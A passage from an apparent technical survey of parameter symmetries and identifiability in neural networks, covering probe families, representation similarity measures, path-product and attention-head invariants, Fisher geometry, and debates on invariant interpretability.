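Even at full rank, the function doesn't fully determine the RSM, because an invertible matrix can change lengths, angles and nearest neighbours, as in Cain's experiment with handwritten digits. The matrix does preserve linear relations, so if one input's hidden vector is the average of two others, the same is true in every other network the theorem covers. A linear probe can also predict a property equally well from the last layer of any of these networks, provided its training doesn't penalise large weights.

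### What follows for probes

Lee and Kondor turn this observation into a rule for choosing probes. If hidden coordinates are determined only up to an affine map, a family of probes shouldn't depend on which coordinates are used. For any probe in the family and any affine change of coordinates, the family should contain a probe that gives every input the same score in the new coordinates as the original probe gave in the old ones. They also require the family's scoring functions to form a finite-dimensional linear space, to keep the family small so that success reflects the representation rather than the probe's power.

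They prove that, apart from the space containing only the zero function, only one sequence of such spaces exists: all polynomials of degree at most 0, at most 1, at most 2, and so on. Linear probes with a bias are the degree-1 case. For example, suppose the family contains z₁², the square of the first hidden coordinate. Replacing z₁ with z₁ + z₂ introduces the cross term z₁z₂, and replacing it with z₁ + 1 introduces a term in z₁. Continuing in this way gives every polynomial of degree at most 2. If the family instead contains relu(z₁), it must also contain the shifted copies relu(z₁ + t). These are linearly independent for different values of t, so no finite-dimensional space can contain them all.

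In a test on artificial 64-dimensional data, Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates and converted a full quadratic probe to match. Its scores changed by at most about 10⁻¹¹. A probe limited to 50 chosen squares and products had an R² of −18 after the same change, far worse than always predicting the mean, which gives an R² of 0.

The argument is strongest for the last layer of a network whose readout has full rank. In a hidden ReLU layer of a fixed architecture, the known symmetries only reorder and rescale neurons. The family of weighted sums of squared neuron activations is stable under those changes, but not under all affine maps. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that earlier layers may have different symmetries and so allow other families of probes.

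They also consider a collection of linear probes, which they call a bank. The bank's "probe-visible quotient" treats hidden vectors as a single point if they get the same score from every probe. If the probes on two models compute the same set of functions of the input, then the two quotients match in exactly one natural way, which pairs points with equal scores. A network's readout is a bank of linear probes, so this extends the last-layer theorem to readouts without full rank.

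To test the idea, Lee and Kondor trained 11 safety-related probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, and moved them to Mistral-7B, which is from another developer. To do this, they ran both models on the same unlabelled texts and fitted a linear map between the visible parts of the two representations, using no labels from Mistral. The results below are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

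| Concept | Qwen-7B (source) | Mistral-7B | Randomly initialised control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Most of the probes transferred well, but the jailbreaking probe lost most of its usefulness. The exact theorem doesn't predict these results, because Qwen and Mistral don't give the same outputs. The results are evidence that two separately trained models share linear structure, at least for these concepts.

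The quotient discards directions that no probe in the bank uses, so concepts outside the bank should transfer badly. In a second experiment, a probe for privacy violations, which was outside the bank, scored 0.677 on Mistral through the quotient and 0.929 through a map between full hidden vectors. Lee and Kondor count the lower score as an advantage, because the higher one comes with no sign that the bank covered the concept. But the sign they propose, the fraction of a probe's direction that lies in the span of the bank, depends only on the source model, so we could compute it as a warning and still use the map between full hidden vectors.

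### Outputs that nearly agree

Two trained networks almost never give exactly the same scores, so the theorem is useful in practice only if networks with nearly equal outputs have nearly equivalent representations. Whether they do depends on how we measure closeness.

Nielsen and colleagues start with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single input it is

Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p′(y)),

where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities for each label y, and they average it over inputs. They prove that two models can have a divergence as small as we like while their representations stay far from any linear map of each other. It is enough to have one more label than there are hidden dimensions.

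An easily checked version of their construction has two hidden dimensions and four labels. In the first model, images with labels A, B, C and D have hidden vectors of length 1 that point east, north, west and south. Each label's readout vector has length ρ and points the same way as its images' hidden vectors. The second model is the same except that the directions for B and C are swapped. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because A and C are opposite each other in the first model and at right angles in the second.

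Both models give the correct label the highest score, and a larger ρ makes them more confident. Increasing ρ from 3 to 10 reduces the KL divergence from about 0.13 to about 0.00045 and leaves the hidden vectors unchanged. The models still assign different probabilities to unlikely labels. With ρ = 10, the first gives label B a probability of about e⁻¹⁰ on an image of A, and the second gives it about e⁻²⁰. The KL divergence weights each label by its probability, so this difference adds almost nothing to it.

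When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the readout vectors from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for representations that differ only by an invertible linear map, never rose above 0.001. They also conclude that if every input has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cross-entropy loss in training and still have dissimilar representations.

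They looked for the same effect in real networks by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two hidden dimensions in the last layer. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. These differences resemble those in the construction, but the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, nearly as large as their test losses of about 1.2. The example therefore shows that networks with similar performance can arrange their classes differently, but it doesn't show that this happens in practice when the divergence is small.

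Lee and Kondor prove a positive result by measuring closeness in the raw scores. If the root-mean-square distance between the two models' score vectors is at most ε, then some linear map takes the first representation to within a root-mean-square distance of ε/σ from the second. Here σ is the smallest singular value of the second model's readout Λ\*, which is the smallest factor by which Λ\* stretches any hidden vector. The bound holds because Λ\* has a left inverse, which recovers hidden vectors from scores and magnifies errors by a factor of at most 1/σ.

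This doesn't contradict the result about KL divergence. In the four-label example, the score vectors are √2ρ apart on every image and the smallest singular value is also √2ρ, so the bound is 1 for every ρ. Since the hidden vectors have length 1, mapping them all to zero would also satisfy this bound. The best linear map misses each vector by about 0.71, however small the KL divergence becomes.

The factor 1/σ also shows that the freedom of wide layers returns gradually as σ shrinks. If an extra neuron has outgoing weight 0.001 instead of 0, the readout may have full rank, and exact agreement then determines the representation up to a linear map. But changing that neuron's activation by 1 changes the scores by only 0.001, and less precise measurements can't rule out the change. When σ is tiny, such measurements therefore leave some directions of the representation poorly determined, even if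 the readout has full rank.

Nielsen and colleagues also construct a distance between output distributions that guarantees similar representations when it is small enough. It compares log-probabilities, rescaled so that each label and each input counts fully, and takes the largest of several measures of how much their differences vary. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, their measure of dissimilarity is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, so ε must be less than 1/(2M), or about 0.00065 for a 768-dimensional representation. The CIFAR-10 networks weren't close enough for the bound to be informative. On artificial data, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations, even where the bound guaranteed nothing.

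### Earlier layers

The discussion so far concerns the last hidden layer, where only a linear map separates the representation from the scores. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove a result about how much the representation at an earlier layer can vary between optimal training runs, assuming that all such runs give the same output function.

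How closely a network's outputs determine the representations in a given layer depends on how much the layers above it distort distances. Suppose those layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. If L is 0, the outputs determine the distances between hidden vectors, so the representations from runs with the same outputs can differ only by a rigid map (a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts). For larger L, the representations agree up to a rigid map with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). The square root grows quickly at first, reaching 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%.

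Nelson and colleagues call their condition mild, but many classifiers will satisfy it only with a large L. A good classifier gives almost the same output for very different pictures of cats, so it must shrink distances a great deal somewhere. A neuron with no influence on the output violates the condition for every L, because changing its activation moves the hidden vector but doesn't change the output. The result fits autoencoders better, because they compress an input and then reconstruct it, so they must preserve most distinctions between inputs. In small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, reducing the decoder's distortion made the hidden representations of separate runs agree more closely.

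Nelson and colleagues also compared pretrained models from separate training runs, measuring the average mismatch as a fraction of the largest distance in the representation space. For two runs of the language model Pythia-160M, the mismatch was 0.219 after the best reordering of coordinates, 0.150 after the best rigid map and 0.131 after the best linear map. For the last layer of a ResNet-18 image classifier, it was 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. Nelson and colleagues describe the alignment of the language models as excellent, but an average error of 13% is far from exact equivalence, and the linear map removed only about 40% of the mismatch that remained after reordering.

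### When a symmetric function forces symmetric layers

A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way. For example, if a program outlines the objects in a photograph, rotating the photograph should rotate the outlines. Invariance is the special case in which the output stays the same. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* proves that, under an identifiability assumption, if a network's function is equivariant, then each of its layers must be too.

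In the absolute-value network, for example, flipping the sign of the input has the same effect as flipping the signs of both incoming weights, and the output is still |x|. All two-neuron networks that compute |x| differ only by rescaling and reordering their neurons, so these operations must turn the old weights into the new ones. Here, swapping the two neurons does this, so the hidden activations must swap whenever the sign of the input flips.

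In the version rescaled by 10, the matching operation is a swap combined with rescaling. Doing it twice returns every activation to its original value, just as flipping the sign twice does. The same reasoning works for deeper networks and other groups of transformations. Each transformation of the input gives new weights with the same function. Identifiability guarantees that exactly one symmetry of each hidden layer accounts for these weights. Because that symmetry is unique, the symmetries combine in the same way as the original transformations.

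The theorem needs the parameters to be identifiable only after we remove neurons that are inactive or duplicate others. The absolute-value network with the extra neuron relu(x + 2) shows why we remove them. Its two active neurons have the symmetry, but its full hidden layer doesn't, because it has no neuron relu(−x + 2) to swap with the extra one. Removing such neurons also makes the theorem compatible with Sevetlidis's conclusion that a function doesn't determine equivariance when we can append unused coordinates.

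Earlier identifiability theorems supply the assumption for tanh networks and several other kinds, but not for deep relu networks in general, and the paper doesn't cover skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For relu the conclusion can be false. The function x₁ + x₂ stays the same when we exchange its inputs, and one way to compute it is

relu(2x₁ + x₂) − relu(−2x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₁) + relu(−x₁).

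Exchanging the inputs turns 2x₁ + x₂ into x₁ + 2x₂. No neuron in this layer detects x₁ + 2x₂ or any multiple of it. The pairs of opposite neurons cancel the nonlinearity, so the layer can behave like a linear one.

The paper's experiments show both outcomes. The researchers trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and, halfway through training, added a penalty that encouraged the right response to left-to-right mirroring. With tanh in the first layer, most of the 64 neurons had weights that were mirror-symmetric or had a partner with mirrored weights, sometimes with the signs reversed. Mirroring the image therefore reordered their activations and flipped some signs, as the theorem predicts. GELU, like relu, satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. In the GELU autoencoder, many neurons instead had partners with exactly opposite weights, which let the network pass its input through almost linearly.

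## Which quantities are the same for all equivalent parameters?

If we describe a network only by invariants, the description doesn't depend on where in the orbit training ended. Which quantities are invariant depends on the symmetry group. For example, if a neuron has incoming weight w, then w² stays the same when we flip the neuron's signs, a symmetry of tanh networks, but changes when we rescale the neuron, a symmetry of relu networks.

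A set of invariants is complete if any two orbits differ in the value of at least one invariant. A complete set is minimal if removing any invariant makes it incomplete.

For a single relu neuron with w ≠ 0, the product a·w and the sign of w form a minimal complete set of invariants under positive rescaling. We already saw that the product alone isn't complete, and the sign alone doesn't distinguish relu(x) from 2 relu(x).

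### Products along paths

In a deeper relu network, a path runs from one input to one output through one neuron in each hidden layer. Rescaling a neuron by c multiplies its incoming weights by c and divides its outgoing weights by c. Each path through the neuron contains one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the product of the weights along the path stays the same. With biases, we also need paths that start at a neuron's bias, and the same cancellation works for them.

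The absolute-value network has two paths, with products 1 · 1 = 1 and −1 · 1 = −1. After we rescale the first neuron by 10, the product along its path is still 10 · 0.1 = 1. In a network without biases, the slope of the output at a given input is the sum of the products along the paths whose neurons are all active. Here the slope is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x.

Path products are not quite complete. Flipping the signs of all of a hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights preserves every path product but usually changes the function. When no weight is zero, path products determine the weights up to positive rescaling and these sign flips. To see why, suppose two networks have the same path products, and compare two paths that differ only in where they start. The ratio of their products is the same in both networks, so each first-layer neuron's incoming weights differ between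 the networks by one common factor. Repeating this layer by layer shows that the networks differ only by one non-zero factor per hidden neuron. Adding the sign of one incoming weight for each hidden neuron rules out negative factors and makes the set complete under positive rescaling.

The full set of path products is much larger than necessary. A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons, one output and no biases has 1,000 paths but only 210 weights. Each of the 20 hidden neurons can be rescaled freely, which leaves 190 independent quantities, and a suitable choice of 190 path products determines the other 810.

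### Totals over neurons with the same crease

Path products change when the same function is divided differently among neurons. For networks with one hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues found invariants that also stay the same when neurons are split, merged or added without changing the function. Their derivation starts from the identity relu(z) = ½|z| + ½z, which separates a neuron's crease from its linear part.

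We put all neurons with a crease in the same place into one class. For each class q, the total is

β_q = Σ ‖(wⱼ, bⱼ)‖ aⱼ,

where ‖(wⱼ, bⱼ)‖ is the length of the vector of a neuron's incoming weights and bias. The linear parts of all neurons add up to a residual,

r(x) = ½ Σ aⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

to which we add the output of any constant neurons. If (w_q, b_q) is a vector of length 1 that describes the crease of class q, the network computes

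f(x) = Σ β_q · ½|w_q·x + b_q| + r(x).

Four small networks, all with their creases at x = 0, show how this works:

| Network | Total β | Residual r(x) |
|---|---|---|
| relu(x) + relu(−x) = \|x\| | 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 2 | ½(x − x) = 0 |
| 0.1 relu(10x) + relu(−x) = \|x\| | 10 · 0.1 + 1 · 1 = 2 | ½(x − x) = 0 |
| 2 relu(x) | 1 · 2 = 2 | ½ · 2x = x |
| relu(x) − relu(−x) = x | 1 · 1 − 1 · 1 = 0 | ½(x + x) = x |

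Rescaling changes neither quantity. We need both to tell functions apart, because |x| and 2 relu(x) have the same total, while 2 relu(x) and x have the same residual.

The neuron relu(x + 2) with outgoing weight 0 has a total of √5 · 0 = 0, the same as if it were absent. The network 2 relu(x) + relu(5 − x) − relu(x − 5) − 5 also computes |x|. Its total is 2 at x = 0 and √26 − √26 = 0 at x = 5, and its residual is 0.

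Theiss and colleagues prove that two networks of this kind, possibly with different widths, lie on the same orbit exactly when all their totals and their residuals agree, so the totals and residual are a complete set of invariants for this family of symmetries. For ReLU, each orbit is an entire fibre, so the totals and residual are equivalent to the function and contain no information about how it is divided among the neurons. Path products contain some of that information because they only have to be invariant under a smaller group.

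### Attention heads

A change of basis inside an attention head leaves the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O unchanged. These products are also complete if all four matrices have full rank. To see this for queries and keys, suppose W_Q W_Kᵀ = W′_Q W′_Kᵀ.

1. The columns of this product span the same space as the columns of W_Q, and also the same space as the columns of W′_Q. So W′_Q = W_Q A for some invertible matrix A.
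2. Substituting gives W_Q W_Kᵀ = W_Q A W′_Kᵀ. Because W_Q has full column rank we can cancel it, which gives W′_K = W_K A⁻ᵀ. The two heads therefore differ only by a change of basis.

In GPT-2 small, W_Q and W_K together have 98,304 entries per head. Their product has 589,824 entries, but its rank is at most 64, so only 94,208 of these can vary independently. The difference, 98,304 − 94,208 = 64², is the number of flat directions.

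The order of the heads doesn't matter, so the invariant for a layer is an unordered collection of pairs, each containing one head's query-key product and value-output product. The products have to stay paired. Suppose one head attends to the previous token and copies it, while another attends to the first token and suppresses it. If we exchange their value-output products, the layer still has the same query-key products and the same value-output products, but it computes a different function.

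*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) proposes describing and training attention through products like these instead of the separate matrices. It lists only rotations as symmetries of queries and keys, because it applies the same matrix to both. Applying any invertible matrix to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys also leaves their dot products unchanged.

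With rotary position embedding, W_Q W_Kᵀ is still invariant but is no longer a complete invariant. It gives the scores for tokens at distance zero, but the scores at distance r depend on W_Q R_r W_Kᵀ. If the group includes rotations of the residual stream, a rotation R replaces W_Q W_Kᵀ by RᵀW_Q W_KᵀR in every head, which preserves the product's singular values but not its entries.

### Similarity measures

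Researchers usually compare layers by their activations instead of their weights, and each similarity measure has its own group of transformations that leave it unchanged. The representational similarity matrix (RSM), also called a Gram matrix, does not change when the hidden vectors are all rotated or reflected in the same way.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is also unchanged by shifts and uniform scaling of the activations. To compute it for two networks, we subtract each neuron's mean activation over the inputs, compute both Gram matrices, treat each matrix as one long vector, and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A value of 1 means the centred Gram matrices are proportional.

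Principal angles compare subspaces. With N inputs, each neuron's activations form a vector in N-dimensional space, and a layer's neurons span a subspace. The first principal angle between two layers is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen.

*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) lists these angles among the measures that do not change under rotations and uniform scaling. The angles do not change even under an arbitrary invertible linear map of the hidden vectors, because the new combinations of neurons span the same subspace. Angles between directions in the hidden space itself, such as those of two linear probes, are generally preserved only by rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

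Rescaling the first neuron of the absolute-value network by 10 changes the inner product of the representation of the input 1 with itself from 1 to 100. For the inputs 1, 2 and −1, the CKA between the original and rescaled representations is about 0.985, and all principal angles between them are zero.

The angles are also zero between the original network and the one with relu(x + 2) added, because the larger subspace contains the smaller one. If both layers have as many linearly independent neurons as there are inputs, each spans the whole N-dimensional space. All the angles are then zero whatever the networks compute, so the comparison needs more inputs than neurons.

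| Quantity | Stays the same under | Doesn't determine |
|---|---|---|
| Path products | rescaling of relu neurons | on which side of its boundary each neuron is active |
| Class totals and residual | rescaling, reordering, splitting, merging and adding neurons | how the neurons divide the work |
| Unordered pairs of W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O | changes of basis inside heads, reordering of heads | the separate matrices; with rotary embedding, scores between distant tokens |
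| Gram matrix (RSM) | rotations and reflections of hidden vectors | single neurons, what later layers do |
| CKA | the same, plus shifts and uniform scaling | the same, plus overall size |
| Principal angles | any invertible linear map | lengths, cosines and nearest neighbours |

None of the three similarity measures is invariant to exactly the symmetries of a hidden ReLU layer. Rescaling individual channels by positive factors is a symmetry of the layer, but it changes the Gram matrix and CKA. All three measures are also invariant to rotations, most of which are not symmetries of the layer. The score by Godfrey and colleagues, computed by rescaling each channel to unit length and then searching for the best reordering, fits this layer better. Principal angles have the right invariance for a last hidden layer with a full-rank readout, because the function determines that layer's representation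 up to an invertible linear map.

A similarity measure also leaves out the layers that use the representation. Two-neuron networks that compute |x| and x can have identical hidden layers, which gives a CKA of 1. Han found the same problem in damaged language models. Training a damaged model to restore its internal representations brought its CKA with the original to about 0.99 in each layer. But its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 100 to 10,000 times higher than the original's, and its top predictions almost never matched the original's. Training it to match the original's outputs instead brought its perplexity to within about 1% of the original's and made their top predictions agree 98% of the time, without making the representations any more similar.

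If a student network keeps its teacher's later layers, copying the teacher's activations exactly also reproduces its outputs exactly. The basis of the activations becomes arbitrary only when the later layers can change too. Han therefore goes too far in concluding that a student should learn invariants of its teacher and in calling direct activation matching "ill-posed".

### Different objects with the same invariants

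An invariant can seem to distinguish all inequivalent parameters but fail to do so. *Stable Recovery of Matrix Gauge Classes from Pointwise Invariants* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies symmetric matrices H(x) that vary with a parameter x, such as the energy matrix of a molecule whose shape depends on x. Two families of these matrices are equivalent if the same orthogonal matrix turns one into the other at every x.

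The eigenvalues at each x are invariant, but they don't determine a family up to a fixed change of basis. For example, one family could be constant while another has the same eigenvalues but eigenvectors that turn as x changes. We therefore also need the couplings A_mn, which measure how fast eigenvector n turns towards eigenvector m. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the sign of A_mn is too, but its square is invariant. Zhou and colleagues call these squares 2-loops, because they correspond to going from m to n and back.

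For 3 × 3 matrices, the eigenvalues and the 2-loops still aren't enough. Take two families with the same constant eigenvalues and these constant couplings:

| | A₁₂ | A₂₃ | A₃₁ | A₁₂A₂₃A₃₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First family | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second family | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

All the squares are 1. The families differ in the sign of one coupling, and flipping the sign of an eigenvector always changes the signs of two couplings, so flips can't turn one family into the other. The product of the couplings around the triangle has opposite signs in the two families. It is invariant because each eigenvector appears in it twice, so any sign flip cancels.

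Zhou and colleagues checked this numerically by fitting a model to the invariants of a known 3 × 3 family, with up to 100 random starts. Each fit matched the invariants it used to within about 3 × 10⁻⁹. But the fitted family was 3.4 away from the equivalence class of the true family when the fit used only eigenvalues, and 1.3 away when it also used the 2-loops. With the triangle product, the distance fell to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

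They also prove that the eigenvalues, 2-loops and products around longer loops together form a complete set if no two eigenvalues ever coincide and the couplings link all the eigenvectors at every x. If H depends on several parameters, the set must also include products of couplings for different parameters.

These matrices are not network weights, but rotating the residual stream also applies one orthogonal matrix to many others at once. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and a layer has two heads. In one network, both heads have the query-key product diag(2, 1), the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. In another, the products are diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2). Each head has the same singular values in both networks. But the heads of the first network respond most strongly to the same direction, and those of the second to different directions, so no rotation turns one network into the other.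 The trace of the two matrices' product is 5 in the first network and 4 in the second, and a shared rotation can't change this trace.

Traces of such products, taken over all lengths, are also complete for Zhou's families. However, products of k matrices at s values of x require s^k evaluations.

### Moving along and across orbits

We can split any small change of the weights into a part along the orbit and a part perpendicular to it. For a ReLU neuron with one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight a, the orbit is a curve on which a·w is constant. At the point (w, a), the direction along the curve is (w, −a) and the perpendicular direction is (a, w).

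The Fisher information is a matrix that measures how much small parameter changes alter the distribution of the outputs. If we add Gaussian noise with variance 1 to the output, this matrix is the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the inputs, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Moving along the orbit doesn't change any output, so a vector v tangent to the orbit satisfies ∇f · v = 0 for every input, and multiplying the Fisher information by v gives zero. For the neuron above and x > 0, ∇f = x(a, w), which is perpendicular to (w, −a).

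The Fisher information can also be zero in a direction that changes the function. In the absolute-value network, this is true of the direction of the second neuron's outgoing weight when all the inputs are positive.

As we saw with noise in the weights, the effect of a small step away from the orbit depends on where on the orbit the step starts. So the steepness or flatness of the loss in weight space can differ between equivalent parameters.

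In *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, Wang and Wang apply this split to attention. They find that the quotient is a smooth space for generic weights. The Fisher information assigns zero length to moves along an orbit, but it gives a usable measure of distance on the quotient. The ordinary gradient of the loss has no component along the orbit, since the loss is constant there. The natural gradient, which corrects the ordinary gradient using the Fisher information, is then well defined as a step perpendicular to the orbit.

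If we gradually change a head's invariant products and then return them to their starting values, always moving the weights perpendicular to the orbit, the weights can end up at a different point on the orbit from where they started. Geometers call this displacement holonomy. For small loops, it is measured by the curvature of the split between directions along the orbit and directions perpendicular to it. Wang and Wang prove that this curvature is generically non-zero for attention.

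It is zero for positive rescaling of relu neurons. Perpendicular moves conserve ‖w‖² − ‖a‖², as gradient flow does, and each orbit of a neuron with non-zero weights has only one point with a given value of this difference. For queries and keys, perpendicular moves conserve W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K. If this matrix is zero, the queries and keys can still come back rotated or reflected, so two routes from the same weights to the same products can give different query coordinates.

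A third paper, *Curvature Meets Bispectrum* (Wang and Wang, 2026), relates the curvature of the quotient, with distances given by the Fisher information, to the bispectrum, an algebraic invariant from signal processing. Shifting a periodic signal changes the phases of its Fourier coefficients but not their sizes, so the sizes are invariant but contain no information about phase. The bispectrum multiplies three coefficients whose frequencies add up to zero, so the phase changes from the shift cancel. The product is therefore also invariant, but it keeps information about relative phases, much as the triangle product keeps relative signs.

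Wang and Wang prove that, in a linearised regime, the curvature gives a lower bound on the energy of the bispectrum. The bound held in 98.9% of their tests on models with 4 to 24 heads. Because the bound is proved, the exceptions probably come from models outside the linearised regime or from numerical error. Two models with different energies can't be equivalent, but the energy alone is probably not a complete invariant, so models that aren't equivalent may have the same energy.

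### Must an explanation be invariant?

Some researchers want to require explanations to be invariant. In *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, John Wentworth proposes that an interpretability method should give the same answer whichever coordinates we use for a layer's activations. He allows any smooth, reversible change of coordinates that the next layer undoes, including non-linear changes such as switching to polar coordinates.

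Such a large set of changes preserves very little. Near a single input, only the rank of a layer's Jacobian stays the same. For example, if a layer turns 512 numbers into 512 others by way of a 22-number summary, it does so in any coordinates. Across the whole space, topological facts also stay the same, such as whether the inputs that a layer sends to zero form one circle or two. Sparsity isn't preserved, because we can always choose coordinates in which every layer is sparse. Wentworth guesses that low-dimensional summaries would provide a bit less than half of what interpretability needs, and topology a little more. He concludes that we have to restrict the allowed coordinate changes further, perhaps to those that aren't too sensitive to small changes in the weights.

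The absolute-value network shows why we need to restrict which changes of coordinates are allowed. Exactly one of its two neurons is active at x = 1. Under Wentworth's requirement we would have to discard this fact, because a rotation can make both coordinates non-zero, although no parameter symmetry can. A commenter on his essay suggested allowing only changes that leave the result a neural network, which leads back to parameter symmetries. Another pointed out that relu already privileges a basis. Wentworth replied that relu isn't enough once we allow non-linear changes. That is true, but it is also a reason not to allow non-linear changes.

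Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that existing definitions of interpretability give no formal way to test for it. They propose four conditions:

- *Inference equivariance.* Translating an input into the user's terms and letting the user predict the result gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
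- *Information invariance.* The model has an intermediate variable that keeps what the task needs and discards the rest.
- *Concept-closure invariance.* Concepts keep their meaning when we translate between the model's terms and the user's.
- *Structural invariance.* The model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

These conditions concern the relation between a model and its user, not changes to the weights. Inference equivariance depends only on the function a network computes, so it holds for every network in a fibre or for none. Information invariance, like compression, can vary within a fibre if we apply it to a hidden layer.

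In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reply that Barbiero and colleagues don't explain how violating a symmetry makes existing methods fail. They also warn of a streetlight effect. If explanations have to respect symmetries that humans find interpretable, researchers may overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour but doesn't respect those symmetries.

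For weight symmetries, we can say exactly what fails. Rescaling one neuron changed which input was nearest to −1, and changing the basis made one of Lee and Kondor's probes much worse than always guessing the mean. Weight symmetries come from the architecture, so the streetlight worry is less serious for them than for conditions based on human concepts.

Joshi and colleagues still use invariance to define identifiability. They call a quantity identifiable up to an equivalence class if it is constant within each class and differs between classes, which makes it a complete invariant. But they want the permitted size of the classes to depend on the task. For binary classification, it is enough to know the representation up to an affine map. Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, requires knowing the subspace that corresponds to a concept. Editing a single piece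 of knowledge requires knowing individual elements of the representation.

The architecture also limits how much invariance we should ask for. François and Ravera, who favour invariant descriptions, acknowledge that elementwise activation functions, layer normalisation and biases tie much of a transformer to particular coordinates. An explanation can therefore refer to single neurons in a GELU or relu layer, provided it doesn't depend on their order or, for relu, on their scale. If an explanation relies on single coordinates of an ordinary head's queries or keys, we need evidence that training favoured those coordinates.

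## How are invariant quantities estimated?

Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weight w, outgoing weight a and no bias. We give it the input x = 1 a hundred times and each time observe y = a · relu(w) plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. If w is positive, the average observation estimates the product a·w with a standard error of 0.1/√100 = 0.01. A million observations would reduce the error to 0.0001, but we still couldn't distinguish w = 1, a = 1 from w = 10, a = 0.1.

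The likelihood, the probability of the data as a function of the parameters, shows why. If the observations average 1.003, every positive w paired with a = 1.003/w has the same maximal likelihood, so the likelihood surface is a ridge with a level top. The Fisher information is zero in the direction of the orbit. For w = a = 1 and a hundred observations, it is 10,000 times a 2 × 2 matrix of ones. The usual standard errors for w and a can't be computed because they require the inverse of this matrix, which doesn't exist. More data increases the factor of 10,000 but doesn't make the matrix invertible.

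An optimiser will still return definite values for w and a. Where they lie on the ridge depends on where the optimiser started, so their spread over repeated runs doesn't measure how much the data leave uncertain. Averaging the values across runs can also give a network that fits badly. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) average to (5.5, 0.55), whose product is 3.025 instead of 1. For the absolute-value network, averaging the incoming weights (1, −1) with the swapped version (−1, 1) gives (0, 0), and the averaged network outputs zero everywhere. Averaging the networks' outputs avoids this problem, because every network in the orbit has the same outputs. Averaging the product a·w also works for the single neuron. In the absolute-value network, swapping the neurons changes their products from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), so we have to match the neurons before averaging.

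*Quotient EM under Misspecification* (Mallik, 2026) turns this into a general rule for models with symmetries. The object to estimate is the orbit, and no estimator can be expected to drive the error to zero if the error measure distinguishes two points of the same orbit.

### Estimating through an invariant

Tinati and Tu (2026), in *On the Asymptotics of Self-Supervised Pre-training*, give a statistical theory for this kind of estimation. They use a descriptor map D, a set of invariants that is complete near the true orbit. We fit the parameters in the ordinary way, get some ŵ that could lie anywhere along the orbit, and report D(ŵ). With m observations, the error of D(ŵ) is approximately normal for large m, with covariance

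H⁻¹ Σ H⁻¹ / m.

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss with respect to the descriptor, and Σ is the covariance of the loss gradient for one observation. For the single neuron, the descriptor is Ω = a·w and we can use the loss ½(y − Ω)². Then H = 1 and Σ = 0.01, so a hundred observations give a standard error of 0.01, as before.

The theorem requires the best descriptor to be unique and H to be invertible in the directions the descriptor can move. It also assumes a compact symmetry group. Rotations and reorderings form compact groups, but positive rescalings don't, because their factors can grow without limit. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover ReLU neurons, although the direct calculation above still works for them.

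Tinati and Tu apply the theory to three models. For linear features Ax trained only through their inner products, the descriptor is AᵀA. For a model in which a few hidden factors generate the data through a matrix A, the descriptor is AAᵀ. For a mixture of Gaussian clusters, it is the unordered list of cluster centres.

They then ask how much error the missing information adds to a regression on the learned features. If moving along the orbit only rotates the features, the minimum-norm least-squares fit makes the same predictions from every point of the orbit, so the undetermined rotation adds no error. With n labelled examples and k features, the excess error in the regular case is about σ²k/n, the usual error from fitting k coefficients, plus a term from error in the descriptor that shrinks like 1/m.

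### Canonical forms

Someone who has the weights can compute invariants directly. But averaging two networks, or comparing them weight by weight, requires complete parameter settings. One option is to replace each setting with a canonical form.

In a ReLU network, we can divide each neuron's incoming weights by their length and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index* (2023) applies this normalisation to a penalty on the size of the weights. In the simplest case, the smallest penalty over all rescalings is the sum of |a| over the neurons, where a is a neuron's outgoing weight once its incoming weights have length 1.

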